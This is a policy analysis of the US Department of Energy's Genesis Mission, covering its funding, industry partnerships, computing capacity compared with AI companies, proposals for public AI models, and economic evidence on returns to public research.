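DOE and its partners have announced large sums for Genesis, but these are very different kinds of money.

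| Date | Announcement | Sum | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI projects, largely at national laboratories | $320 million | DOE awards |
| March 2026 | Call for proposals on 21 challenges | $293 million | DOE money on offer |
| Mid-2026 | Partnership with Japan | $1 billion | Agreement between governments |
| July 2026 | First 278 projects from the call | Over $250 million | DOE selections, subject to negotiation |
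| July 2026 | Plans of more than 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Commitments, some for later years |
| October 2026 | 12 larger projects | $159 million | DOE awards |
| November 2026 | Total promised by companies and other partners | $2.5 billion | Mostly tools, computing and other support |

Part of the December awards funded the platform itself. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million for the consortium of laboratories that develops the scientific models. Congress had already provided $150 million for such models in a budget law that summer, so not all of this money was new.

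In February 2026 DOE launched a separate consortium through which companies, universities and others can offer resources and find partners. The call for proposals followed in March and drew the largest response in DOE's history. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects DOE chose in July, and national laboratories lead 87. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) warns that selection is not a commitment to provide funding and that DOE may still withdraw a selection. By October there were 297 projects at 369 institutions.

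The July and October awards in the table together exceed the $293 million in the call, so DOE has probably either added money or counted later years. The $5 billion is an even poorer measure of actual spending. A large part of it comes from the Defense Department, which, according to Skinner, said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The 2027 commitment is a plan until Congress provides the money and the department signs contracts. Some of the rest may be research that agencies would have paid for anyway under another name.

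The platform's progress is also hard to judge from outside. DOE showed it to the public on 22 July 2026, about a month before the order's deadline but after "several delays and false starts", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. In the video, a user could choose a model, get an access key and start work without waiting for a purchasing department. The director of the Jefferson laboratory, whose staff had built components of the platform, said he was seeing it for the first time.

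So far, there is more evidence of organisation than of scientific results. Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, says a project with Argonne has cut some materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. That's promising, but Nvidia sells the technology, and faster work is not in itself a scientific result. Most teams have had only a few months, and a nine-month project chosen in July could not finish before spring 2027, so the lack of major results is weak evidence about whether Genesis will work.

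### How companies take part

Some companies give researchers free computing credits or access to their models, while others lend staff or pay for research. Google promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics. Tokens are the pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and companies charge by the token. A company probably values such gifts at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to provide them.

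Nvidia has promised $1 billion in computing, staff and expertise over five years, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. The company takes part in more than 170 first-phase projects and all 14 second-phase ones. Scientists who use free Nvidia computing will probably write software for Nvidia's chips, which would strengthen a norm the company already controls. DOE has some protection against depending on one supplier because Lux and Discovery use AMD's chips.

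Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, believes that under AMD's deal for Lux, the company will buy time on the machine from Oak Ridge at roughly the cost of running it. If he is right, AMD gets a large system on which to develop its products, and DOE gets a machine sooner and for less of its own money. The order also requires DOE to set rules for who owns inventions that come out of these partnerships, including those from AI-directed experiments.

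OpenAI's work at Los Alamos shows how a laboratory can use a company's models on sensitive problems. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own supercomputer, Venado, because a weapons laboratory can't send secret information over the internet to a company's computers, as customers normally do with their questions. The laboratory can keep its data on site, but it depends on OpenAI for better versions and can't easily examine how the company trained the models.

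Such partnerships also give hackers more ways in, because an attacker could go after a poorly protected university or company instead of a laboratory. The nuclear weapons systems are on isolated networks, but CSIS warned before Genesis began that researchers often prepare data, train models and collaborate in less restricted places. It cited Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach sensitive data.

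This is an awkward problem for a platform promoted for its single login and instant access keys. A stolen account might give access to far more than it did when every laboratory had its own system. But DOE can close one account faster than a dozen, and a shared system makes unusual behaviour easier to spot. CSIS recommended checking every user's identity and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. DOE has a group of experts working on a plan for security and user vetting, and the details of that plan will matter more than the choice of a single login.

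### Genesis and ASCI

Genesis uses many of the same laboratories as ASCI, but its mission is much broader than checking nuclear weapons. It now covers 33 challenges, from childhood cancer to particle accelerators, and 20 federal agencies take part. This breadth gives many people in Washington a reason to support it, but makes it hard to say what would count as failure. Some of the work looks more like ASCI. For example, NNSA wants to use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for nuclear weapons, with the government again as the only customer.

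The two programmes also have different kinds of deadline. ASCI's planners were trying to finish before the last designers who had worked on nuclear tests retired. Trump's order set short deadlines for lists and demonstrations, which seem to have helped DOE move quickly. DOE's ten-year goal has less force, because nothing in particular happens if American science has not doubled its productivity by 2035, and few of the officials responsible are likely to be in their jobs by then.

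ASCI's target of 100 teraFLOP/s was easy to measure, though its software milestones were not. Genesis has no target that is as easy to measure for the programme as a whole, but some of its projects do. A team led by the University of California San Diego plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). DOE also has a competition to build, by 2028, a scientifically useful quantum computer that can correct its own errors. Officials could publish a list of such targets and report each year how many the teams had met, which is roughly what GAO asked of ASCI.

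The biggest change is in DOE's buying power. ASCI paid Intel, IBM and others to develop machines that they might not otherwise have built, or not as soon. Genesis's partners have promised at least three times as much as DOE has announced in awards, although mostly in kind. DOE is still a valued customer, and it bought Discovery through an ordinary competition between suppliers. But companies now spend so much more on AI than the government does that DOE attracts them mainly with its scientists, data and reputation. These probably aren't enough to make companies change their chips or models much.

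### Gil's account and what he wants from Congress

Gil has described the goal as an "internet of science", in which laboratories and instruments work together as computers do on the internet. In February 2026 he predicted that research would go a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). If he meant research as a whole, that is far more ambitious than doubling productivity. A hundredfold speedup is more plausible for single steps, such as running a simulation.

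Gil's account after one year is more practical. He expects the laboratories to adapt existing AI models with specialist knowledge and their own data, rather than build leading models on their own. He estimates that about 75% of the tokens used by the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers will have to come from open models, which anyone can download and modify, because using only companies' closed models would cost too much. The laboratories would therefore give up on having the best model and aim to lead in science.

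Gil's favourite example is fusion. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building a reactor called SPARC and, with Genesis money, a digital twin of it. SPARC is due to show by 2028 that it can get more energy out of fusion than it puts in. Gil hopes the twin will help it do so within weeks or months of starting up, and contrasts this with Lawrence Livermore, which took nearly 20 years from the beginning of its effort. The comparison is too favourable to AI because it leaves out the years spent designing and building SPARC. The company was founded in 2018, so success in 2028 would have taken about ten years, and most of the credit would go to engineering done before Genesis existed. A fairer test of the twin would be how many experiments it saves.

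In a *Science* article just after the launch, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler also argued that scientists using AI must produce results that others can verify, with data, methods and code "available for public scrutiny", as AIP reported. If DOE follows this advice, other countries will find it easier to trust and adopt its methods. The advice will be hard to apply to weapons research or to companies' confidential data, and DOE has to decide project by project how much to publish. The partnership with Japan could be an early test of whether other countries adopt DOE's methods. Japan has its own leading supercomputers and doesn't have to accept American methods, so if its scientists take up DOE's data formats and tools, they will probably do so because they find them useful.

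Gil says Congress must spend more on scientific research and pass a bipartisan law writing the programme into statute if Genesis is to last, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. He rejects reports that his office is diverting money to Genesis from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A law would make it harder for a later president to cancel the programme unilaterally, although Congress would still have to approve its funding separately each year. Congress could also use the law to require a baseline for DOE's goal of doubling productivity and an agreed way of measuring progress from it, both of which the goal lacks.

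## Whether state laboratories can lead when companies spend more

Companies build the leading AI models and have far more computing power, money and staff than any public laboratory, so a state that funds laboratories to gain AI leadership may still trail them. This is the main objection to the strategy, and Gil implicitly concedes much of it by planning for the laboratories to adapt other organisations' models.

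### Lockwood's objection

Glenn Lockwood, the engineer who commented on AMD's deal for Lux, worked at Lawrence Berkeley's supercomputing centre before he joined Microsoft. In his notes on government and AI, he writes that American advances in AI research have come "despite, not because of, government investment". He thinks the government has missed its chance to play a significant part in leading AI and will never catch up.

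One of Lockwood's reasons is location. A company can put a data centre wherever it finds space, electricity and cooling, while politics influences where the government builds. He says a 50-megawatt site sounds big to officials but not to the industry. He also thinks companies face more pressure from paying customers than laboratories do from scientists. If Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer is late, some researchers wait another six to twelve months to run a record-breaking simulation, whereas in commercial AI a few months can decide who makes a fortune. He adds that unstable government budgets make it hard to keep partners and skilled staff.

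"Despite" goes too far, because public money helped pay for Brook and ImageNet. The think tank IFP also points to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind later used this data to train AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning model for predicting protein shapes. Lockwood's reasons support a narrower claim, that companies now build large AI systems much faster than governments do. That claim is hard to dispute, and it is enough to cast doubt on the strategy.

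In July 2025, DOE partly addressed the problem of location by choosing four of its own sites where companies may build AI data centres and power stations. But government scientists will get computing time in these data centres only if the contracts provide for it.

### The size of the gap

According to Department of Energy (DOE) slides that Idaho National Laboratory published in May 2026, the department's supercomputers provide more than 4 zettaFLOP/s, or 4 × 10^21 calculations a second, on only about 230 megawatts. The slides don't show how much of this DOE has installed, and most of it still seems to be on order. Power Magazine reported that Nvidia and Oracle expected to have Equinox, with about 10,000 GPUs, running at Argonne in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000, to follow in 2027. Nvidia rates the pair at 2.2 zettaFLOP/s, so Solstice alone would provide about half of DOE's total. DOE's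 *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two more machines, Mission and Vision, which were still plans in July.

The manufacturers' stated peak speeds for El Capitan, Aurora, Frontier, Lux and Equinox add up to well under 1 zettaFLOP/s. Electricity use also suggests limited computing capacity, since El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier together drew only about 93 megawatts in their TOP500 tests.

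Even the full 230 megawatts would be small for a company. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Even if New Carlisle's actual capacity were lower by that factor, it would be over three times that of all the DOE machines in the slides combined. Microsoft plans a campus in Wisconsin of about 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

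Power use is only a rough measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI therefore also counts capacity in H100 equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, counts as two. The DOE figures below are rough conversions from the peak speeds that manufacturers report.

| Machine or site | Owner | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
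| Lux | DOE and AMD | About 25,000 | In service |
| El Capitan | DOE | About 44,000 | In service |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | About 130,000 | January 2026 |
| Solstice | DOE, with Oracle and Nvidia | About 230,000 | Planned for 2027 |
| Prometheus | Meta | About 760,000 | May 2026 |

Lux, the newest of the DOE machines, went live in November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lockwood calls it "modest", and for AI training he's right. If Oak Ridge gave the whole machine to one training run and got 40% of its peak speed, it would do about 10^19 useful calculations a second. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 calculations to train by outside estimates, so Lux could repeat that run in a little over three weeks. Grok 4, from 2025, took perhaps 5 × 10^26, which would take Lux 19 months, during which no other scientist could use it.

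The gap is also widening. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since 2024. SpaceXAI expected to have nearly 1.44 million AI chips by the end of 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). Among the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI tracks, companies' share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public computing power grew 1.8-fold a year and private 2.7-fold. At those rates, the ratio of public to private computing power halves roughly every 20 months.

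Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power in May 2026. DOE's largest machines in service amount to less than 1% of that.

Companies also produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The index counts a model as notable if it has advanced the state of the art, drawn many citations or come into wide use. The count gives a small scientific model the same weight as a new version of ChatGPT, so it probably understates the companies' lead in general-purpose AI.

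In 2023 laboratory staff hoped for more, proposing a programme to build large models for science and security that they said would take a "moonshot" effort. *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor 2023) quotes Rick Stevens of Argonne, who thought it could be several times the size of DOE's $1.8 billion exascale project. That was a lot of money for a laboratory programme, but a one-gigawatt AI campus costs tens of billions of dollars. Genesis may not add much to DOE's own spending. Lockwood believes the $293 million call for proposals took money from other DOE research budgets, although Gil denies diverting funds.

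### What laboratories can do that companies can't

Supporters of the laboratories mostly accept these figures but argue that scale isn't the only thing that matters. Stewart and Maykish, in *AI-for-Science*, call DOE's 17 laboratories a foundation of data, instruments and expertise that "no competitor can replicate". Even a company that can buy a million GPUs can't easily buy an X-ray laser or results from eight decades of nuclear research.

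A newsletter from the Department of Energy (DOE) describes two laboratory projects. At SLAC in California, a digital twin of the accelerator now makes predictions over a million times faster, so operators can adjust the beam for each experiment much more quickly. At Brookhaven, scientists used AI to find two biological molecules that capture terbium, a rare metal. They hope to replace an extraction process of more than 500 chemical steps with one of fewer than five. They haven't built that process yet, and DOE is promoting its own programme, but few AI companies could have done either project alone.

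Owning data, though, doesn't put a laboratory ahead unless it also has people who can use it as well as DeepMind's researchers did with AlphaFold. Scientists around the world spent decades adding protein structures to a public collection, but DeepMind, a private company, trained AlphaFold on them, and two of its researchers shared the Nobel Prize.

Secret data, such as the results of nuclear weapons tests, give the state a firmer advantage. They help with weapons work and with testing AI models for dangerous knowledge, as in NNSA's work with Anthropic, but they do very little to advance AI in general.

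The laboratories also run simulations that need high precision, work that even Lockwood leaves to the government. Physics programs usually store each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. A simulation may go through millions of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can grow until the answer is useless. Training an AI model tolerates rough arithmetic much better because it averages small corrections over a huge number of examples.

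High-precision machines can keep a laboratory ahead in simulation and produce data for training surrogate models, but they don't help it build a better general-purpose model. The laboratories also have to find high-precision chips in a market that, as the National Academies warned NNSA, now caters to much larger customers. Programmers can partly make up for a lack of these chips by splitting each long number into shorter pieces and combining the results, but this is slower.

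Safety research may be the best answer to the objection that companies spend more. Lockwood lists "trustworthiness, safety, and security" among the subjects in which the government has a special interest. A laboratory with nothing to sell can publish faults that a company has a commercial reason to play down in its own product. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the Genesis models team makes open tools for testing whether a model is robust, scientifically valid and safe.

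Some of this work could turn into norms. Slides from the Genesis Mission (2026) recommend four levels of autonomy for AI agents in laboratories. At the lowest, an agent searches the literature or explores data under a spending limit. At the highest, it can control physical equipment, but it must follow a fixed procedure, independent sensors must monitor it, and people must be able to shut it off. The slides also recommend keeping a detailed record of every serious run, including the model, tools, decisions and human corrections. A company that wants its agents to work in DOE laboratories would have good reason to support such a record.

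The laboratories, however, are only partly independent of the companies. They rely on the companies for chips, free computing and models, and so might hesitate to embarrass them. They also need their permission to look inside a closed model.

### Proposals for public models

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, has called for governments to create foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) as a public alternative to corporate AI. Lockwood replies, "Ideally sure, but practical hurdles make this untenable."

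The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) makes a more detailed proposal. It wants the government to own and operate parts of the whole AI supply chain, including data centres, data and models, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat like railways or electricity suppliers. The proposal gives several reasons:

- A contractor might withhold its product because its leaders disagree with government policy.
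- Officials who build AI would be better at judging what companies try to sell them.
- Safety researchers need frontier models that they can examine fully.
- If a superintelligent system appears, the first people to deal with it should be publicly accountable.

Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, thinks the biggest problem is staff. He says the "more affordable mission-driven staff" expected in the proposal do not exist in AI. To compete with companies, the government would have to pay some engineers more than it pays the president. Even then, he says, many of the best would avoid a slow organisation where colleagues who do no work are hard to remove.

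Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million. But he recalls that his own employer, a contractor, kept paying him during one such failure. DOE already uses contractors to run its laboratories, which solves part of this problem and gives the laboratories more freedom over pay than a government agency has. Lockwood makes a similar point when he complains that the proposal ignores DOE's and NSF's long record of working with industry.

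Lockwood is less convincing about contractors that withhold their products. In 2024 he asked when a major technology firm had ever done this, but in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) then suggested that the government might lead the development of defence models, arguing that "We build our own ships". Private shipyards build the US Navy's ships under government contract, so the comparison supports careful contracts more than a state-built model.

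Open-weight models offer laboratories a cheaper form of independence, because a supplier can't switch off a copy that a laboratory already has. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to keep one version for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it on their own computers.

In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited outsiders to help develop a series of such models. The first is Genesis-Science-1, which DOE is developing with Arcee, a small American company. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) promises a model of around a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, before the end of the year. DOE's scientists choose the problems, supply data and judge the results, while Arcee trains the model and has found the computing power for it. In the arrangement that Pruet admired, by contrast, the state paid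 for the giant machines and the universities brought the scientists.

DOE has a different deal with Reflection AI, another American start-up. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection will provide models that DOE can customise, and will use DOE's computers for Genesis projects. As of May, the company had not released a frontier open-weight model.

Lockwood's criticism is a strong argument against the state permanently racing the largest companies, but a much weaker one against projects like these. These projects could also fail, but they cost far less, and DOE would still have the test problems and cleaned-up data for the next attempt.

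### China and Switzerland

China should be a good place for state laboratories to lead, but total research spending is weak evidence of that, because companies do more than three-quarters of the research in both China and the United States. China spent roughly $920 billion on research of all kinds in 2023, against about $950 billion in the United States, according to OECD figures adjusted for price differences. Chinese spending was growing faster, so it has probably moved ahead since.

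Chinese public institutes led for a while. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments support, presented Wu Dao 2.0, then the world's largest AI model by number of parameters. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the work, also co-founded the company now called Z.ai. Yang Zhilin, another contributor, later founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

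Companies now make China's best general-purpose models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is an online retailer and cloud company, and Moonshot raised its money from private investors. These companies benefited from public universities and other state support, but state laboratories didn't build their models.

Stewart and Maykish call ScienceOne, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences unveiled in 2025, "a warning sign" that China's state-led system could define the frontier of research. But the academy built ScienceOne's main language models by further training Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 for science. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also built its science model, Intern-S1, from a Qwen3 model. Gil plans much the same division of labour for the American laboratories. That arrangement may be an effective way to do science, but it is little evidence that a more determined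 state could overtake the companies.

It also weakens Lockwood's objection to an article that urges Washington to match China's investment in research institutions. He objects because he thinks American AI, unlike Chinese AI, advanced without the government's help. But in both countries, public institutions trained people and supported early research, and companies then built the leading models. The Chinese state doesn't have a monopoly on computing power either, as Alibaba's Zhangbei site shows.

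Switzerland offers a purer test because its model came entirely from public institutions. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on Alps, then one of the ten fastest supercomputers in the world. A year earlier, Lockwood had written that he would love to see a government laboratory use such a machine to train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of training it for a few steps and writing a paper. Apertus was trained to completion, but its largest version has only 70 billion parameters.

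A comparison with DeepSeek's V3 suggests that computing power wasn't the main obstacle for Apertus. V3 came out nine months earlier and took about half as much computing to train, yet it was clearly better at mathematics and programming. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter in use, per token of text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 calculations. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24.

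This leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which may have used far more computing than the final run. The Swiss also had other aims. They excluded websites whose owners had objected to AI training, covered more than 1,000 languages, and published their training data and methods along with the model. Even so, much of the difference probably came from skill in designing and training models, which supports Lockwood's view that staff are a bigger problem than machines.

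Apertus is still useful for research because scientists can inspect its training data, which they can't do with most company models, including many open-weight ones. A hospital or government office that needs to know where a model's training data came from may reasonably prefer Apertus to a stronger model.

### Which kind of leadership is left

A state laboratory in the United States or China is very unlikely to have the best general-purpose model again. It could still have the best model for a particular reactor, accelerator or class of materials, where it owns the instrument that produces the data and there are too few customers to attract a company.

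A state laboratory can still lead in science without a frontier-sized computer. The AI Index found that universities still produced more of the most-cited AI papers than companies did, even as their share of notable models fell almost to zero. Researchers can learn a great deal about how AI works by examining the internals of open models, although some behaviour may appear only in the largest closed ones. Laboratories are in a stronger position in research that uses AI, because it still requires experiments, which they are equipped to run. They could lose this advantage if companies build automated laboratories or hire away the scientists who understand the data.

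Laboratories are poorly placed to make their tools the most widely used, since they have no sales staff and few customers. Free tools such as Slurm can spread without either, but Slurm had no good open-source competitor, and Genesis-Science-1 will have several. Arcee itself praises the Chinese open models that "people rely on", which a laboratory in Brazil or India can already download for free. That laboratory will have little reason to switch unless the American model is better at the work the laboratory does.

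## What public research money returns in ideas, people and productivity

A state that can't build the best AI model can still pay for the research that makes such models possible. Governments have done this many times, and economists have good evidence that public research spending raises productivity. They have much less evidence that it puts the paying country ahead, because ideas and researchers move abroad.

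### Who paid for the methods in today's AI

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results instead of showing it the right answers. AI companies use it to make models more helpful and better at reasoning. Much of the modern version comes from Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who began working on it at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s. They were exploring a theory by Harry Klopf, a scientist at an Air Force laboratory, that brain cells seek rewards. The Air Force, NSF and GTE, a telephone company, supported their research for years.

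One problem was how a program could learn from a move in a game before the game was over. In Sutton's method, called temporal-difference learning, the program keeps an estimate V of how good each position is and corrects it after every move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the position before the move, s′ is the position after it, r is any immediate reward, γ is the weight given to future rewards, and α is the speed of learning. If the program estimates its chance of winning at 50% before a move and 70% after it, with no immediate reward, γ at 1 and α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%.

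Much of the benefit went abroad. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in Canada, where he supervised David Silver's doctorate. Silver later led the work on AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, at DeepMind in London. In China, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model. More than 40 years passed between the start of the Massachusetts project and ChatGPT, so nobody could have planned the project as a way to win a race in AI.

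FlashAttention, a memory-efficient way to run a transformer, had a much faster effect. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published it in 2022. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token of a text with the others. For 8,192 tokens, a full table of comparisons has about 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model makes many such tables. Earlier programs wrote each table to the GPU's main memory and read it back, so the chip spent much of its time waiting. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks in the chip's faster built-in memory, keeping running totals instead of storing the whole table. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length.

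In the team's tests, FlashAttention trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, about three times as fast as a popular existing program did. The team used eight GPUs, which many universities can afford. NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the research offices of the Army and Navy helped pay for the work, along with more than a dozen companies. But Nvidia engineers had already published the running-totals trick in 2018, and Google researchers had described a way to avoid storing the table a few months before FlashAttention. Public money probably brought forward a good free version of something companies would have built anyway.

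The transformer was a Google project, but its researchers used a good deal of public science. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation at the University of Montreal in 2014, with Canadian public funding. The transformer also uses shortcuts between layers that Microsoft researchers in Beijing published in 2015. American grants contributed only distantly to this work, yet American companies have profited most from it. A country can evidently take the lead with methods its neighbours funded, if it has companies ready to use them.

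### Separating cause from coincidence

These three methods are famous because they worked, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants. Even a strong correlation between grants and inventions wouldn't do much to prove that the grants caused the inventions, since governments tend to fund fields that already look promising. Economists therefore look for changes in funding that had little to do with a field's prospects.

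*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) estimates that an extra $10 million in grants from NIH, the main US funder of medical research, led to 2.3 more private patents. NIH committees score proposals against others in the same scientific field, but the money comes from institutes that each cover particular diseases. A proposal can therefore miss out because its institute had many strong applicants that year, while an equally good one on another disease wins a grant. The paper compares research areas that got more or less money for this reason, and links the grants to later company patents.

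That is good evidence that grants cause inventions, at least in medicine, but weak evidence of how many AI inventions the same money would buy. Drug companies routinely patent their products, while AI researchers often release their methods freely as papers and code, so a patent count would miss most of what FlashAttention contributed.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examines how large, temporary cuts in federal funding to narrow fields affected the researchers in them. It links the grants of individual researchers at 22 universities to patents, publications and Census Bureau records of their careers. After the cuts, researchers published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more. The papers they no longer produced tended to be of higher quality.

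An earlier version, *The Color of Money* (2020), helps explain this odd combination. When the federal share of a researcher's funding fell, the private share rose, and private funders have more reason to want ownership of the results. With more federal money, researchers were more likely to stay in universities or start companies, and less likely to join an established firm. Ownership of the results matters for technical norms because openness helped Slurm and AES spread. If a company replaces a lost grant dollar for dollar, the amount of research may stay the same, but less of it may be free for others to adopt.

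### From a federal dollar to national output

Studies of individual grants can't capture every benefit to the economy. To estimate the total, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reviewed every significant change since the Second World War in the research funding Congress gave the Defense Department, DOE, NASA, NIH and NSF. They picked out the changes that did not seem to be reactions to the state of the economy or technology and tracked what happened over the next 15 years, using data from 1948 to 2021.

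The 2025 version of "The Returns to Government R&D: Evidence from U.S. Appropriations Shocks" attributes about one-fifth of US business productivity growth since the Second World War to nondefence government research, down from about a quarter in an earlier version. Productivity here means the output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. The paper estimates the yearly return on this research at 140% to 210%, far above most estimates for private research.

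Their central estimate for the direct effect is that 1% more government research capital raises productivity by 0.11%, an elasticity of 0.11. Research capital is the accumulated value of past research, minus what has gone out of date, and it has averaged about 6% of a year's output since the war. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that is $1.8 trillion, so 1% more is $18 billion. If the whole economy benefits equally, a 0.11% gain is worth $33 billion a year, a yearly return of about 183% on the $18 billion. Part of that return pays for upkeep, because at the usual estimate research loses 16% of its value each year. The government would have to spend almost $3 billion a year to keep the extra $18 billion intact.

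The gain also comes late, with productivity barely moving in the first four or five years after Congress provides the money. The effect becomes statistically clear only after 8 to 15 years. If Congress approved the money in 2027, most of the benefit would arrive after 2035. Some AI methods, such as FlashAttention, have spread much faster, but a government that expects to win or lose the lead in AI within five years can't count on the average return arriving in time.

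Economists at the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, are more cautious. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of spending an extra $30 billion a year for ten years, which would raise federal nondefence research spending by about a third. They found that the economy would be about 0.3% larger in 2056 when they treated research as capital, and about 0.1% larger when they instead counted the extra researchers and their training. If the government borrows the money, each federal dollar adds $5.15 of output over 30 years by the first method and $1.98 by the second, after discounting later gains. The headline figure of $3.57, which Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) quotes, is midway between the two.

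Even the lower figure makes research a good investment. But these economists' agreement with Fieldhouse and Mertens is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both of the Budget Office's methods rely heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens's data. Arnaud Dyèvre's study of companies and their patents is a more independent check. Clancy (2025) reports in *May 2025 Updates* that Dyèvre found 1% more government research funding raised productivity by about 0.024% after five years, which Clancy considers broadly consistent with a high return.

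The national estimate relies heavily on the space race, when NASA had some of the biggest changes in funding. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave NASA out, the effect stays about the same size but becomes much less certain. They also find no reliable sign that defence research raises productivity within 15 years. That is a problem for anyone who cites ASCI as the model, because the Budget Office counts NNSA-funded research as defence. They suggest that secrecy and a focus on developing weapons may limit the wider benefits, though they can't rule out that the benefits take longer to appear.

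### Crowding out

Critics argue that public research crowds out private research. A government may pay for work that companies would have done anyway. It may also compete with companies for scientists, raising salaries more than the amount of research. If it borrows the money, interest rates may rise and discourage private investment.

A much-cited review of studies from before 2000 called the evidence "ambivalent", as Campbell and colleagues recall, but later studies have mostly found that public research funding increases private research spending. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies. They relied on changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on whether an industry is about to make a breakthrough. When government-funded research in an industry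 or company rose by 10%, private research there rose by 5% to 6%. These are percentages of different amounts, so they don't mean that each public dollar brought in 50 or 60 cents of private money.

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that an extra dollar of public nondefence research capital brought in at most 20 cents of private research capital. For defence, the figure reached 85 cents after about five years, but private research later fell below its starting level. The Budget Office assumes 25 cents for nondefence research. Ouellette (2018), reviewing the NIH study in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments*, also notes the lack of measurable crowding out.

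The interest-rate objection is stronger, but the effect is small. Under the Budget Office's capital method, each research dollar adds $5.41 if the government pays for it by cutting other spending, and $5.15 if it borrows.

On this evidence, public research money does not generally crowd out private spending in the United States, but it doesn't attract enough to multiply a small budget many times over. None of these studies covers the present AI boom, in which companies are competing fiercely for a few thousand researchers and for the available chips. NSF's planned $636 million for AI in 2024 was far too little to displace much private spending, so a more realistic worry is that companies are crowding out universities.

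### Why a high return is not a lead

A state could earn an excellent return on research without getting ahead of other countries, because they may gain as much as it does. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to productivity in 69 foreign countries from 1980 to 2019. When Congress added research money worth 1% of existing federal research capital, average productivity in those countries was about 1% higher after 12 years. Productivity rose by up to 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, compared with 0.7% in OECD members.

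They calculate that the United States captures between 45% and 57% of the productivity gains from its nondefence research, depending on how they weight the other countries. These figures are probably too high because they leave out many countries that may also have gained. They call American public research "plausibly among the largest unintentional development programs in the world".

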